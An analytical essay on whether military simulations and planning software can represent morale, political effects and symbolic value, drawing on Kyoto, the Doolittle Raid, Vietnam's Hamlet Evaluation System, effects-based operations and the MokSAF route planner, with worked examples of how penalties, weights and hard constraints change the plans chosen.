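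Adding the psychological model always changed the results. In one series, a blue force and a red force met face to face on different kinds of terrain. The odds of victory changed in every case, and at least one soldier in ten fled. Hodges and colleagues estimate that leaving out human behaviour typically distorts results by about 20 or 30 percent, and by about 60 percent in a few cases. They worry that simulations with super soldiers may be misleading senior commanders, and that attaching caveats to the results won't prevent this.

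### Do the simulations show that morale can be represented?

The team's hypothesis was that adding human behaviour would always change the outcome, "to varying degrees". It is hard to see how this could have been false, since a simulation in which some soldiers hesitate or run will produce different casualties from one in which nobody does. Hodges and colleagues call the result unsurprising. An unrealistic rule, such as making soldiers flee when a dog barks, would also have changed the outcomes. A change in the outcome shows that a rule matters within the simulation, but not that the rule is true. To test that, somebody would have to compare the simulated battles with real ones and see whether adding fear made them more alike.

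The runs also tested Silver's model of fear, but only its general ideas, because the full version was too complex to add. They did not test RAND's 29 factors. The team began work afterwards on building those factors into OneSAF. It first tested rules in a tabletop game with miniature soldiers, based on the fighting between the Iraqi army and the Islamic State in Mosul, and then programmed some of them into the infantry simulation. For example, a soldier who hesitates waits five seconds before firing again. A soldier who freezes cannot move or fire, and this affects the will to fight of comrades who see it.

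For the influence of soldiers on one another, they used an equation from research on small groups. If $y_i^{(t)}$ is soldier $i$'s disposition to fight at time $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$y_i^{(t+1)} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j^{(t)} + (1 - a_i)\, y_i^{(1)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of influence that comrade $j$ has on soldier $i$, and $a_i$ is how much soldier $i$ goes by his comrades instead of by his own starting disposition. Take a soldier who starts at 0.8 among comrades who average 0.4. If $a_i$ is 0.5, he moves to $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. If $a_i$ is 0.9, he drops to 0.44. Suppose the programmers have decided that soldiers run when they fall below 0.5. This soldier then stays in one case and runs in the other, and the only difference is a number that somebody had to choose.

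Hodges and colleagues acknowledge that analysts would set the strength of the ties between soldiers from their own assessment of the unit's cohesion, and the team expected to need "significant tuning" for every new scenario. Developers normally tune a simulation by comparing it with real events, but the researchers found little data that measured both how people perform and the pressures acting on them. Such data is hard to collect because soldiers in an exercise know they aren't in mortal danger, and nobody is free to take measurements in a real firefight. The researchers also expected computing time to be a problem, since they had tried the rules on a blue force of only nine soldiers and wanted to scale up to a brigade.

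The sceptical reading of the runs is mostly right, because the team showed that a program can include a number for will to fight and that results depend on it, but did not show how to find the right number before a battle. Connable, who led much of this research, seems to have reached a similar view. In *From the Editor* (2026), his introduction to the Marine Corps University articles, he writes that a reliable general model of human will is "highly unlikely" ever to exist, and that conclusions about will are always going to be somewhat subjective. Bills goes further, saying that no quantitative method exists for analysing a force's willingness to fight.

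The fact that the numbers for morale are guesswork is not a good reason to keep using super soldiers, because leaving morale out is also a guess. It assumes that troops never break, which has been true of almost no army in history. Connable compares the study of will to fight with military intelligence, which commanders use even though it is always uncertain and incomplete. This seems fair, as long as the commander is told about the uncertainty. In the Lanchester example, a staff that picked 20 percent as the break point and reported a defeat would mislead its commander about as much as one that ignored morale and reported a victory. It would be better to report that the larger force wins if it can bear losses of more than about 23 percent, and then ask people who know the troops whether it can.

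### Afghanistan and Ukraine

Two recent wars suggest that those people may also be wrong. In August 2021 the Afghan army, which the United States and its partners had trained, collapsed within days as the Taliban took control. The next month Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the army had "simply melted away", often without firing a shot, and that this took everyone by surprise (The Times of Israel, *US Joint Chiefs chairman calls Afghan war a ‘strategic failure’*).

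Austin said the Pentagon had missed the depth of corruption and poor leadership among senior Afghan officers, the damage President Ashraf Ghani did by frequently replacing his commanders without explanation, and the "snowball effect" of deals between Taliban commanders and local leaders (Michigan Public, 2021). Corruption and leadership are both on RAND's list, so an analyst using it would at least have had to address them.

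The snowball effect is harder to capture with a list of ratings. A garrison deciding whether to hold out has to consider whether its neighbours will, and each garrison that makes a deal gives the next more reason to do the same. Two armies with almost identical ratings could therefore fare very differently, depending on what the first few garrisons did. Outside events also mattered. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that the 2020 Doha agreement between the United States and the Taliban had affected the Afghan forces' morale, according to The National's *Trump admin wanted even faster Afghanistan pullout, Gen Milley says* (2021). Pentagon leaders said that President Ghani's sudden flight from the country in August also affected it deeply, and ratings made the previous spring could not have included that.

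Milley thought the US military was surprised because it had lost sight of the Afghan forces' true condition when it stopped sending advisers into the field with them some years earlier. "You can't measure the human heart with a machine," he said. Advisers probably would have noticed things that didn't appear in reports on equipment and training. But American officers had plenty of direct contact with the South Vietnamese army, and Connable thinks they too often applied personal impressions to the whole force. In 1968 General Creighton Abrams called the performance of the army's 18th Division "miserable". In 1975, as the country collapsed, the same division held off a force three times its size at Xuan Loc. Abrams may have been right about the division in 1968, since seven years is long enough for a unit to change, but the Americans had not learned from close contact how it might change.

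The United States made the opposite mistake with Ukraine. McIntyre cites Senator Angus King, who said at a 2022 hearing that the country had overestimated the Afghan army's will to fight and underestimated the Ukrainians' within a year. Because the errors went in both directions, a planner can't correct American estimates by adjusting them all by a fixed amount.

General Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, was asked what part combat motivation had played in Ukraine and answered, "I think it has been everything." His answer has the same weakness as a multiplier fitted after the event, because will to fight is a tempting explanation for any result that the equipment tables didn't predict. Ukraine also had Western weapons and an enemy whose invasion was badly planned, and its survival doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

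McIntyre, a US Army major, is more concerned about how American planners treat their own side. In mission analysis, a staff writes down its assumptions so that it can look for evidence that they are wrong. McIntyre argues that US planners rarely write down the assumption that their own soldiers will keep fighting, and so do not check it. American doctrine encourages this. The Army's 2025 operations manual mentions will to fight 18 times, mostly as something to destroy in the enemy. It deals with the will of American troops only in a passage on disinformation and in the mission of Army bands. Many wargames have the same gap, because their simulated units carry out every order without hesitation. McIntyre wants planners to treat will to fight as a capability that can run short, and to protect it by choosing achievable objectives and a tempo that the troops can sustain. A staff could do this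 without a number for morale, but it would have to add the assumption to the plan without prompting, because software that simulates tireless units will not flag that it is missing.

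## Can political effects and symbolic importance be calculated?

The political effect of an action depends on people who may be thousands of miles away, whereas morale, though hard to observe, is a state of particular soldiers, and a battle eventually shows whether they will fight. If a brigade shells a town, the townspeople, the enemy, an allied government and the voters at home will all hear about it, and they may disagree about what it meant. A planning agent can estimate how many buildings the shells will destroy, but to estimate the political effect, it would have to predict how each audience will interpret the damage and respond.

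Symbolic importance is difficult to calculate for a related reason. Unlike the weight a bridge can carry, a shrine's importance depends entirely on how people regard it, so an engineer couldn't measure it by surveying the building. Symbolic importance can also change during a war. An ordinary town may become a symbol after two armies have fought over it for months, because neither government can then explain to its public why it is giving the town up. If a staff gave every town a symbolic value before a campaign, the fighting would make some of those values out of date.

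Audiences also respond to one another. Suppose the shelling angers both an ally's voters and its members of parliament. The voters protest, so the members criticise the operation, and their criticism brings more voters onto the streets. Let $s$ be each group's anger on first hearing the news, and suppose that each group adds to this a fraction $m$ of the other group's anger. Both then settle at a level $r$ where

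$$r = s + m\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{s}{1-m}$$

If $s$ is 1, the anger settles at 2 when $m$ is 0.5, at 5 when $m$ is 0.8, and at 10 when $m$ is 0.9. A staff might estimate $s$ fairly well from an opinion poll, but it can observe $m$ only during a crisis, and a small error in $m$ can double the answer. Real politics is more complicated, since a government can also calm its voters, but a more realistic model would require guessing more numbers of this kind.

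### Kyoto

In May 1945 a committee of American officers and scientists met in Robert Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos to discuss targets for the atomic bomb. According to the minutes in Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), the committee wanted important targets in urban areas more than three miles across, which a blast could damage effectively and which other bombers were unlikely to attack before August. It ranked Kyoto first and Hiroshima second.

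A target database would have supported that ranking. Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes a data sheet on Kyoto from early July. The sheet listed a major rail connection between Osaka and Tokyo, factories making ordnance and aircraft parts, and a new plant that could build an estimated 400 aircraft engines a month. More than a million people lived in the city, many in wooden houses that would burn easily.

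The committee treated Kyoto's cultural standing as a reason to bomb it, noting that the city was an intellectual centre whose people would be "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon". Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, treated it as a reason to spare the city. When General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told him the list of cities on 30 May, Stimson said he did not want Kyoto bombed. As Groves remembered it, Stimson explained that Kyoto was the former capital and a cultural centre. A database entry rating the city's cultural importance as "very high" would have been accurate, but Groves and Stimson could have cited it in support of opposite decisions.

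They disagreed because they wanted different things from the Japanese. The committee wanted the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan, and a first use spectacular enough for the whole world to notice. Stimson was also thinking about the years after the war. His diary, in *Department of the Army Files*, records that on 24 July he warned President Truman that the bitterness after such a "wanton act" might make it impossible to reconcile the Japanese to the United States rather than to the Russians. He wanted a sympathetic Japan in case the Soviet Union attacked in Manchuria. Engine production figures could not help anyone choose between these aims.

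Groves persisted. *Department of the Army Files* also prints a July cable from George Harrison, one of Stimson's officials, telling Stimson that the military advisers still favoured his "pet city". Stimson won because he had the authority to refuse and Truman backed him.

Stimson's motives remain uncertain. According to a popular story, he spared Kyoto because he had spent his honeymoon there. Wellerstein, in *Announcing DOOMSDAY MACHINES* (2024), concludes that this is probably a myth. Stimson visited in 1926 and 1929, more than thirty years after his wedding, and the second visit lasted one night. Wellerstein thinks Stimson's reasons were both personal and strategic. Writers in Kyoto's *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (2025) suggests that he also felt guilty about the firebombing of other Japanese cities, which he had disapproved of but not stopped. If so, he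 may have made the argument about the Russians partly to justify something he already wanted, and a staff officer who recorded only his stated reasons would have missed the others.

Japan's later friendship with the United States doesn't prove that Stimson's forecast was right. The two countries became allies even though the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so perhaps they would have become allies even if Kyoto had been destroyed too. Or perhaps losing the old capital would have caused a lasting resentment that losing the other two cities did not. Nobody can test this, so an analyst can't learn from the case how much symbolic targets matter.

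Stimson's reasoning also became distorted when he passed it on to Truman. Stimson thought of Kyoto as more of a civilian city than Hiroshima, which had a large army base. Truman seems to have understood this as a contrast between a civilian target and a military one, and wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one". Writers in Kyoto puts the civilian share of the bomb's victims at perhaps 90 percent. Kyoto had war factories and Hiroshima had primary schools, so they differed in degree. Anyone who labels a city either "civilian" or "military" in a database risks misleading the next reader in the same way.

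### The Doolittle Raid

On 18 April 1942 sixteen American bombers under Lieutenant Colonel James Doolittle took off from an aircraft carrier and attacked Tokyo and several other Japanese cities. The raid did little material damage for what it put at risk. It destroyed 112 buildings and killed 87 people, according to HistoryNet. Fifteen of the bombers crashed in or near China, and the Soviet Union kept the sixteenth, which landed at Vladivostok. The operation also risked half of the US Navy's carriers in the Pacific, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Doolittle Raid*. A planning agent that compared the likely damage with the ships and aircraft at stake would have ranked the raid near the bottom of its options.

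Two weeks after Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt asked his military chiefs for a way to attack Tokyo directly, to show Americans that their country could carry the war to Japan. The planners also hoped the attack would please the allies, make Japan bring equipment home from other fronts, and create a "fear complex" among the Japanese.

The raid lifted American spirits, but in Japan it seems to have caused at least as much anger as fear, partly because some of the bombs and bullets killed schoolchildren. HistoryNet quotes the interrogation of a captured Japanese sergeant, who recalled a father writing to a newspaper that he would join the army to avenge his child. One letter can't show how the whole country felt, but the planners had not intended this reaction.

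The effect on Japan's commanders may have been far more valuable. The Naval War College Museum's *Assessing the Strategic Impact of the Doolittle Raid* (2015) discusses a post-war study by Commodore Richard Bates. Popular histories often quote his remark that there was "no serious strategical reason" for the raid, but he also argued that it had serious consequences. The Japanese high command was under great pressure to prevent another attack and brought forward its operation against the American base at Midway. As a result, two of its carriers, with about 140 aircraft, missed the battle in which Japan lost four other carriers.

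The Strategy Bridge's *Bombers over Tokyo* disputes this, because Admiral Yamamoto was already planning to attack Midway by February. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the naval staff doubted his plan and the army was reluctant, and the Naval History and Heritage Command says the raid ended both obstacles. It is unclear whether the plan would have gone ahead without the raid. The raid also left the Americans weaker in the Coral Sea in May, because the two carriers they had used returned too late to fight there. If the raid did help to cause the Japanese defeat at Midway, its most important benefit was not among the planners' listed aims.

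The Chinese suffered the most. Japanese troops swept through the coastal provinces where the airmen had come down, destroying airfields and massacring civilians. The Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, put the deaths at 250,000, a figure nobody can now confirm. Smithsonian magazine's *The Untold Story of the Vengeful Japanese Attack After the Doolittle Raid* reports that American officials had expected the Japanese to retaliate and deliberately withheld details of the raid from Chiang.

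So the Americans did not lack a forecast for China, at least in outline. Suppose that an analyst had predicted all the other consequences as well. A program could then have scored the raid as

$$V = \sum_a w_a\, r_a$$

where $r_a$ is what the raid would do for or to group $a$, and $w_a$ is how much that group counts. Better intelligence can improve the estimates of $r_a$. It can't supply $w_a$, because someone must decide how many Chinese villagers' lives a lift in American morale is worth. By going ahead in secret, American leaders made that decision without having to write down a number. A program would have required one, and some of them might have hesitated to type it.

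### Grading the hamlets of Vietnam

In January 1967 the US mission in South Vietnam began trying to measure political progress across the whole country. The mission's aim was "pacification", which meant bringing the countryside under the government's control and winning over its people. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet each month, from A for completely pacified down to E, with a further category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. He followed standard criteria on thirty-five topics. Some were fairly concrete, such as Viet Cong attacks, schools and drinking water, but one was the government's "response to popular aspirations". Officials at province level reviewed the grades, and a computer in Saigon compiled them.

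The Army soon commissioned an outside audit. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues interviewed advisers in forty districts and sent teams of Saigon University students into 106 hamlets to question 543 villagers and 66 local officials. The researchers used these interviews and the system's criteria to produce their own ratings, then calculated how well the advisers' grades correlated with them.

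| Advisers' grades compared with ratings based on | Overall | Security topics | Development topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers' interviews | 0.07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs' interviews | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' judgment of all the interviews | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in grades, and one of 0.14 for about 2 percent. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was reasonably reliable for following security trends, and "basically sound" as a reporting device for the country as a whole. They were less sure about development, and did not trust individual hamlet grades.

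The study's overall verdict seems generous. The advisers' grades were within one letter of the villagers' in 69 percent of hamlets, but the study also reports that random matching would have produced 67 percent, because so few grades were in use. On the other hand, the correlations probably understate how good the advisers were. The interviewers could not enter the most dangerous hamlets, so the study compared grades only over the middle of the scale, where it is hardest to tell hamlets apart. The villagers could answer questions on only sixteen of the thirty-five topics, and some may not have trusted a stranger taking notes.

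Much of the disagreement about development came from poor information. Wells, clinics and schools are easier to count than loyalty, so advisers and villagers had no deep reason to differ about them. But 22 of the 40 advisers could not speak Vietnamese, and they were less likely than the others to show a good awareness of non-military problems. A third of all the advisers visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, as did 7 of the 11 who considered their district insecure, so advisers had the least information where the government's control was most in doubt. The researchers recommended language training, more civilian advisers and clearer instructions, all of which could have helped.

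An adviser might also have inflated his grades because they could be read as a report on his own work. The audit found no evidence of this, and no upward drift in grades over an adviser's tour. The pattern of errors partly supports that finding. The advisers were more optimistic than the other sources about development but, if anything, slightly more pessimistic about security, whereas an officer who simply wanted to look successful would presumably have exaggerated both. However, he might have been more careful about security because he had to drive through the area. Pool and colleagues still thought the temptation was real enough to recommend that officers' performance reports reward candour over progress. Exaggeration could also have entered earlier, because three-quarters of the advisers relied partly on the district chief, a government official with his own reasons to report good news.

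Pool and colleagues say that they tested reliability, meaning whether different observers agree, but not validity, meaning whether the grades match the truth. They had no independent measure of pacification to compare the grades with. Even with better data, perfect honesty and full agreement among observers about a hamlet's new school, the grade would not have shown whether the parents who sent their children there would also warn government troops about an ambush.

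Averaging hides political information too. When the researchers combined the villagers' answers, two Ds, a C and two Bs became a C. A hamlet where everyone found the government mediocre would get the same grade as one where half the people liked it and half did not. A commander about to move troops through the second hamlet would want to know which families liked the government.

The military later developed the system further. ctrlall's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a personal site that collects the official manuals, lists a program called "Bayesian Score". The later files contain both answers to questions about each hamlet and scores from a model. A computed score can make grading more consistent across advisers, but it still does not measure what the villagers would do.

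### Effects-based operations

The hamlet system graded a situation, but effects-based operations, which the US military took up in the following decades, also required forecasts. Planners began with the effect they wanted, such as an enemy government's decision to stop fighting, and worked back to the actions that should produce it. With related methods, they analysed the enemy as a set of connected systems and looked for the points where an attack would have the widest consequences.

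Engineers can calculate which districts will lose power if a bomb destroys a particular substation, and reconnaissance can confirm it the same night. But planners also wanted to know whether the blackout would turn people against their government or against whoever had dropped the bomb, and engineers can't calculate that from the grid's wiring diagram.

On 14 August 2008 General James Mattis, the Marine who led US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using effects-based operations. The order had wide influence because his command shaped the doctrine and training that the services share. Mattis says in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that the approach assumes unachievable predictability, requires impossible knowledge of the enemy and encourages headquarters to micromanage. He cites Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, in which Israeli planners hoped to create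 a "cognitive perception of defeat" in the enemy, largely through precise air strikes. Several later assessments blamed this doctrine for the army's poor performance.

Mattis still accepted that the approach had been useful against "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways, where planners can measure the results. He also kept the analysis of key points for targeting, regular checks on an operation's progress, and the study of a society's history, culture and politics. He wanted officers to consider political effects without believing they could calculate them.

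Mattis's point about the enemy's free will is more persuasive than his argument that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of an action because war has an infinite number of variables. Weather forecasts are useful even though the atmosphere also has a great many variables, but an enemy, unlike a storm, can respond to a prediction. If planners conclude that losing its television stations will make a government give in, the government can prepare other ways to reach its people, or pretend to be weakening in order to draw more bombs onto empty studios. Successful use of such a model may teach the enemy how to defeat it. The Israeli case is weaker evidence. Mattis acknowledges that the army did badly for several reasons, and one complaint he quotes, that thousands of officers could not understand the terminology, is more a fault of writing than of prediction.

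Supporters replied that Mattis had condemned a distorted version of the idea. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original idea neither required perfect intelligence nor stifled initiative, and that others had misapplied it. Many of the defenders were airmen, whose service had an interest in keeping a doctrine that emphasized air strikes, just as the Army and Marines had an interest in removing it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won’t Do It* gives their best argument. They say General Tommy Franks planned the 2003 invasion of Iraq only as far as the end of major combat. If he had begun by describing the Iraq he wanted to leave behind, he would have had to ask what resources he needed to achieve it. This seems right, but it supports asking the question, which Mattis also wanted, and does not show that anyone could have computed the answer.

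Meanwhile DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had been funding an attempt to compute such answers. Its COMPOEX programme linked models of a country's politics, economy and society so that planners could try out a campaign on a simulated country. Such a system is much harder to validate than a model of a bomb, because engineers can test a bomb repeatedly but a country goes through a particular intervention only once. If analysts adjust the model until it reproduces what happened, it is open to the same objection as Dupuy's multipliers. They could ask experts on the country whether the simulated events look plausible, but then the model can be no better than the experts. Experts who were surprised by the collapse of the Afghan army in 2021 would probably have approved a model in which it held out. A convincing test would require publishing forecasts for many interventions in advance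 and counting how many came true, but this would take decades, and both the countries and the model would have changed by the end.

### Is a rough model better than a hunch?

A commander who has no model still has to act on some belief about political effects. Modelers often argue that a rough explicit model is better than an unstated hunch, because others can find the mistakes in it. In the Hamlet Evaluation System, for example, advisers wrote down a grade for every hamlet, so Pool and colleagues could discover that the development grades were much less reliable than the security grades and recommend fixes.

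But this is an argument for making beliefs explicit, which doesn't always require numbers. Stimson's diary contains no calculation, yet a reader can see what he expected and dispute it. Groves could have answered that the Japanese would resent the destruction of any city, or that fear of the Soviet Union would drive them towards the United States whatever happened to Kyoto. A reader of the Target Committee's minutes could likewise ask why professors in Kyoto should understand an atomic explosion better than dockworkers in Hiroshima.

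A further advantage of numbers is that a program can combine and compare them, but people tend to pass on a number without the doubts that came with it. An adviser who has seen a hamlet once in three months may give it a C with great hesitation. By the time the C reaches Saigon and becomes part of a national average, that hesitation is lost. The general's colleagues can at least recognise his hunch as a hunch, and discount it if they know that he has been wrong before.

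A staff can therefore reasonably calculate the links in the chain that behave like a power grid and state the rest as predictions that could later be proved wrong. It might write that if the brigade shells the town, the ally will withdraw its battalion within a month, and name the people who think so. This is still a guess, but it specifies the audience and the expected reaction, and the staff can check after a month whether it was right. If the brigade spares the town, however, the staff will never find out what the ally would have done.

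## How does a vague concern become something planning software can use?

A staff may be fairly sure that an ally will withdraw its battalion if the brigade shells a certain town, but planning software can't use that belief until someone turns it into an entry that changes the plan. There are only a handful of ways to do this. For one town, a staff might try any of the following:

| Form | What the staff might enter | What the software does |
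|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | An outline around the old quarter | Rejects any plan that puts a shell or a vehicle inside it |
| Penalty | 30 minutes added to any route down the main street | Uses the street only if that saves more than 30 minutes |
| Weight | Political acceptability as 40 percent of a plan's score | Ranks whole plans by their total scores |
| Required waypoint | The clinic, where the column must drop off medicine | Finds the best route that includes the clinic |
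| List | The mosque, the school and the waterworks, with coordinates | Checks every target against the list |
| Numerical limit | The number of civilian deaths the brigade may risk on its own authority | Refers any strike with a higher estimate to a superior |
| Statement of intent | "Take the bridge and keep the town's goodwill" | Nothing, if it is a route planner |

Entering a concern as a forbidden zone or as a penalty affects its meaning. A forbidden zone is normally a hard constraint, a condition that a plan may never break. A penalty lowers a plan's score for doing something undesirable, but the software may still choose that plan if the gain is large enough. With a penalty, the order "keep out of the main street" could become "keep out of the main street unless it saves half an hour", a difference that would matter to the people who live there.

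### Forms that staffs already use

Staffs used most of these forms long before they had software. In mission analysis, they list what their superiors require, such as keeping one company in reserve, and what their superiors forbid, such as shelling the town. In US joint doctrine, a requirement is called a constraint and a prohibition is called a restraint. The US Army calls both constraints, as programmers do.

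Artillery staffs draw zones on maps. In American doctrine, a unit may fire into a no-fire area only if the headquarters that set it up approves the particular mission, or if the unit is defending itself against an attack from inside the area. In a restrictive fire area, units must follow stated restrictions, such as a ban on certain munitions, unless they first get clearance from the headquarters that imposed them. In a free-fire area, any unit may fire without asking. Staffs label each zone with the headquarters responsible and the period for which it applies, so a gunner who questions a no-fire area around the old quarter can see whom to ask and when it expires.

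Penalties are less familiar. An officer might tell a driver to avoid the village if he can, and let him decide how much trouble to go to. A program needs a number for how much trouble avoiding the village is worth.

Unlike the other forms, the statement of intent is meant for situations that the planners did not foresee. A captain who reads "take the bridge and keep the town's goodwill" can work out that he shouldn't park his vehicles in the cemetery, although nobody drew a zone around it. A language model that can read the same sentence might not work this out.

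### The MokSAF cost map

In the 1999 MokSAF simulation, three players acted as commanders who each chose the vehicles for a platoon and had to get it to a shared meeting point on time without running out of fuel. Their maps showed soil, roads, freeways, buildings, rivers and forests. The route-planning agent treated the map as a grid of pixels and rated how hard each one was to cross, based on the platoon's speed there.

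A planner might route a platoon of tanks and ambulances across a map with pixels 50 metres wide, scoring each pixel by the time needed to cross it. The platoon moves at the speed of its slowest vehicle. If the tanks can do 45 kilometres an hour on a road and the ambulances 80, the platoon crosses a road pixel in 4 seconds. On soil the tanks might do 30 and the ambulances only 15, so each pixel takes 12 seconds. The planner will therefore choose a road over a direct line across the soil if the road is less than three times the distance. Some ground is closed to some units altogether. Payne and colleagues mention that a player who started on an island could leave it only with amphibious vehicles or with infantry on foot.

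Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the best route. A real map has thousands of pixels, but four places are enough to show how it works. Suppose a platoon at a depot has to reach a bridge. It can drive 9 minutes to a school and then 6 minutes to the bridge, or 12 minutes to a quarry and then 15 minutes to the bridge.

1. From the depot, the algorithm records that the platoon can reach the school in 9 minutes and the quarry in 12.
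2. It continues from the school, which has the lower total, and finds that the platoon can reach the bridge in 15 minutes.
3. It continues from the quarry, because 12 is less than 15 and a short cut might still turn up, but the bridge is 27 minutes away by that route.
4. The lowest remaining total is now the 15 minutes for the bridge itself. Any other route would have to be at least as long, so the algorithm stops.

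The last step works only if no cost is negative, which limits what a staff can express through costs. A commander may want the column to pass through a village so that the people there feel protected. If the staff entered this as a large negative cost, the plan with the lowest total cost might have the column circle the village repeatedly. A required waypoint avoids this problem because the planner finds the best route to the village and then the best route onward. MokSAF's players also had to visit certain points on the way. But a waypoint only ensures that the column reaches the village, not that the drivers slow down or that the officer in front stops to talk to the elders.

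For concerns that were not on the terrain map, the commander drew shaded rectangles. Payne and colleagues describe these as areas that the platoon "should avoid", while Lenox, Payne and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Aiding for Individual and Team Planning Tasks*, call them "prohibited areas". The designers chose rectangles because a user can easily draw one and see whether it is in the right place. But a rectangle doesn't show why the commander drew it. One around suspected mines looks the same as one around a fuel depot that another commander is using, and the planner treats them identically, even though driving through the depot would only annoy the other commander.

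The designers knew that translation could be hard work. Lenox and colleagues suggest that it may take up the largest part of a commander's effort, and users complained about having to steer the planner with rectangles. Payne, Lenox and colleagues report in *Agent-Based Support for Human/Agent Teams* that MokSAF monitored the user's progress and could suggest switching to a different planner, for example if the user was struggling to define several intangible constraints.

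One alternative was to have the user mark permitted zones instead of forbidden ones. *Task characteristics and intelligent aiding* (Lenox, Hahn and colleagues, 2000) describes a "cooperative" agent that searched for a route only inside regions the user had drawn. If a commander forgets about a shrine, a planner with forbidden rectangles may send tanks past it, but a planner confined to a drawn corridor will do so only if the shrine is in the corridor. However, the second planner can't find a good route outside the corridor that the commander never thought of, and finding such routes is one of the main reasons for having a planner.

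### Twelve minutes for a school

Payne and colleagues' rule for exercises was to avoid routes near schools in term time unless the platoon had only light vehicles. In the example above, the road past the school takes 15 minutes and the detour by the quarry takes 27. The commander has tanks and wants to follow the rule.

If the commander draws a rectangle around the school, the software sends the tanks by the quarry, as he wished. But it also does so in August, when the school is empty, and it sends a platoon of light trucks the same way. His rule has four conditions: the platoon is on an exercise, the route is near a school, it is term time, and the platoon has heavy vehicles. The rectangle keeps only the condition about being near a school, and it replaces the vague "near" with an exact boundary, so a route ten metres outside it counts as perfectly acceptable.

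Suppose the platoon must reach the bridge within 20 minutes. With the rectangle in place, no route is fast enough, and the planner can only report that the task is impossible. This result is useful because the commander learns that his two requirements are incompatible and can decide which one to give up.

He could use a penalty instead. If the planner adds $p$ minutes to the cost of any route past the school, it chooses the detour only when

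$$15 + p > 27, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 12$$

With a penalty of 11 minutes, the software counts the school road as 26 minutes and sends the tanks past the playground, but with a penalty of 13 it counts the road as 28 minutes and sends them on the detour. A penalty of 1 minute doesn't change the route, and on this map a penalty of 500 has the same effect as a rectangle. So in choosing the penalty, the commander decides whether keeping tanks away from the school is worth 12 minutes of the platoon's time.

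If the staff tries numbers until the route looks right on one map, the number they settle on may give the wrong route on another. On this map, 13 looks right. But if they use 13 at another school, where the detour takes 25 minutes longer than the direct road, the tanks will drive past that school. This would be correct if the commander thought that avoiding a school was worth 13 minutes, but nobody asked him.

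When the school has a penalty instead of a rectangle, the planner chooses the school road however large the penalty is, because only that road meets the 20-minute deadline. It doesn't report a conflict. The staff could make the deadline flexible by adding 2 minutes to a route's score for every minute the platoon is late. The detour would then score $27 + 2 \times 7 = 41$, and the school penalty would have to exceed 26 to keep the tanks away. The value needed for one concern therefore depends on how the staff has expressed the others.

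A user might not notice other choices, such as how the planner applies the penalty. If it does so for each pixel, the tanks may cut across a corner of the zone, because that adds only a small penalty. If it does so once per platoon, forty tanks add the same penalty as one.

A programmer could put back most of the conditions that the rectangle leaves out. Let $E$, $T$ and $H$ each be 1 if the platoon is on an exercise, if it is term time, and if any vehicle is heavy, and 0 otherwise. The school road then costs

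$$15 + p\,E\,T\,H$$

and the penalty disappears in August because $T$ is 0. Nothing about this was beyond the computers of 1999. It does require someone to define "heavy", to enter the term dates and to keep them up to date for every school on the map, which is a lot of work for one rule. A commander with 15 minutes to plan, as MokSAF's players had, will probably draw the rectangle.

### Weighing speed against politics

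In MokSAF, commanders could also combine several goals in one formula, with a weight for each. Staffs do something similar on paper when they use a decision matrix to compare courses of action. They list the criteria, give each a weight, score every plan on every criterion, and add up the weighted scores. In the US Army, the chief of staff or executive officer usually sets the weights, following the commander's guidance.

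Suppose plan A scores 9 for speed and 4 for political acceptability, while plan B scores 5 and 7. If speed has weight $w$ and political acceptability has the rest, $1 - w$, the totals are

$$A = 9w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 5w, \qquad B = 5w + 7(1-w) = 7 - 2w$$

Plan A wins when $4 + 5w > 7 - 2w$, which means when $w$ is greater than $\frac{3}{7}$, or about 0.43.

| Weight on speed | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
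|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.4 | B |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 | B |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | A |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 5.8 | A |

Few officers could say why speed should count for 0.5 and not 0.4, yet that difference decides which plan ranks higher. The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores. If the staff gives plan A a 5 for political acceptability instead of a 4, its total with speed weighted at 0.4 rises from 6.0 to 6.6, and it beats plan B. The political score summarizes how several audiences might react, so a one-point error would not be surprising.

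Adding up scores also lets a very good score on one criterion make up for a terrible one on another. If plan C scores 10 for speed and 1 for political acceptability, where 1 means that the ally leaves the coalition, it gets 6.4 with speed weighted at 0.6 and beats plan B. Doctrine partly guards against this by having the staff discard unacceptable plans before comparing the rest, which in effect applies a hard constraint before any weights. Somebody still has to decide at what score a plan becomes unacceptable.

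An officer who already has a favourite plan can also adjust the weights until it wins. Most of the officers in Thunholm's experiments had a favourite early on, so this temptation must be common. A staff could reduce the harm by reporting the weight at which the winner changes, for example "Plan A is better if speed counts for more than three sevenths", along with the winner itself. The commander could then at least see what he has to decide.

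### No-strike lists and casualty limits

Armed forces turn political judgments into data on a large scale when they choose what not to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction since replaced, required each regional command to keep a no-strike list in a central database, including hospitals, schools, embassies, and religious and historical sites. Each entry needed an outline of the building as accurate as one made for a target, and ideally a note of how long the occupants would be there.

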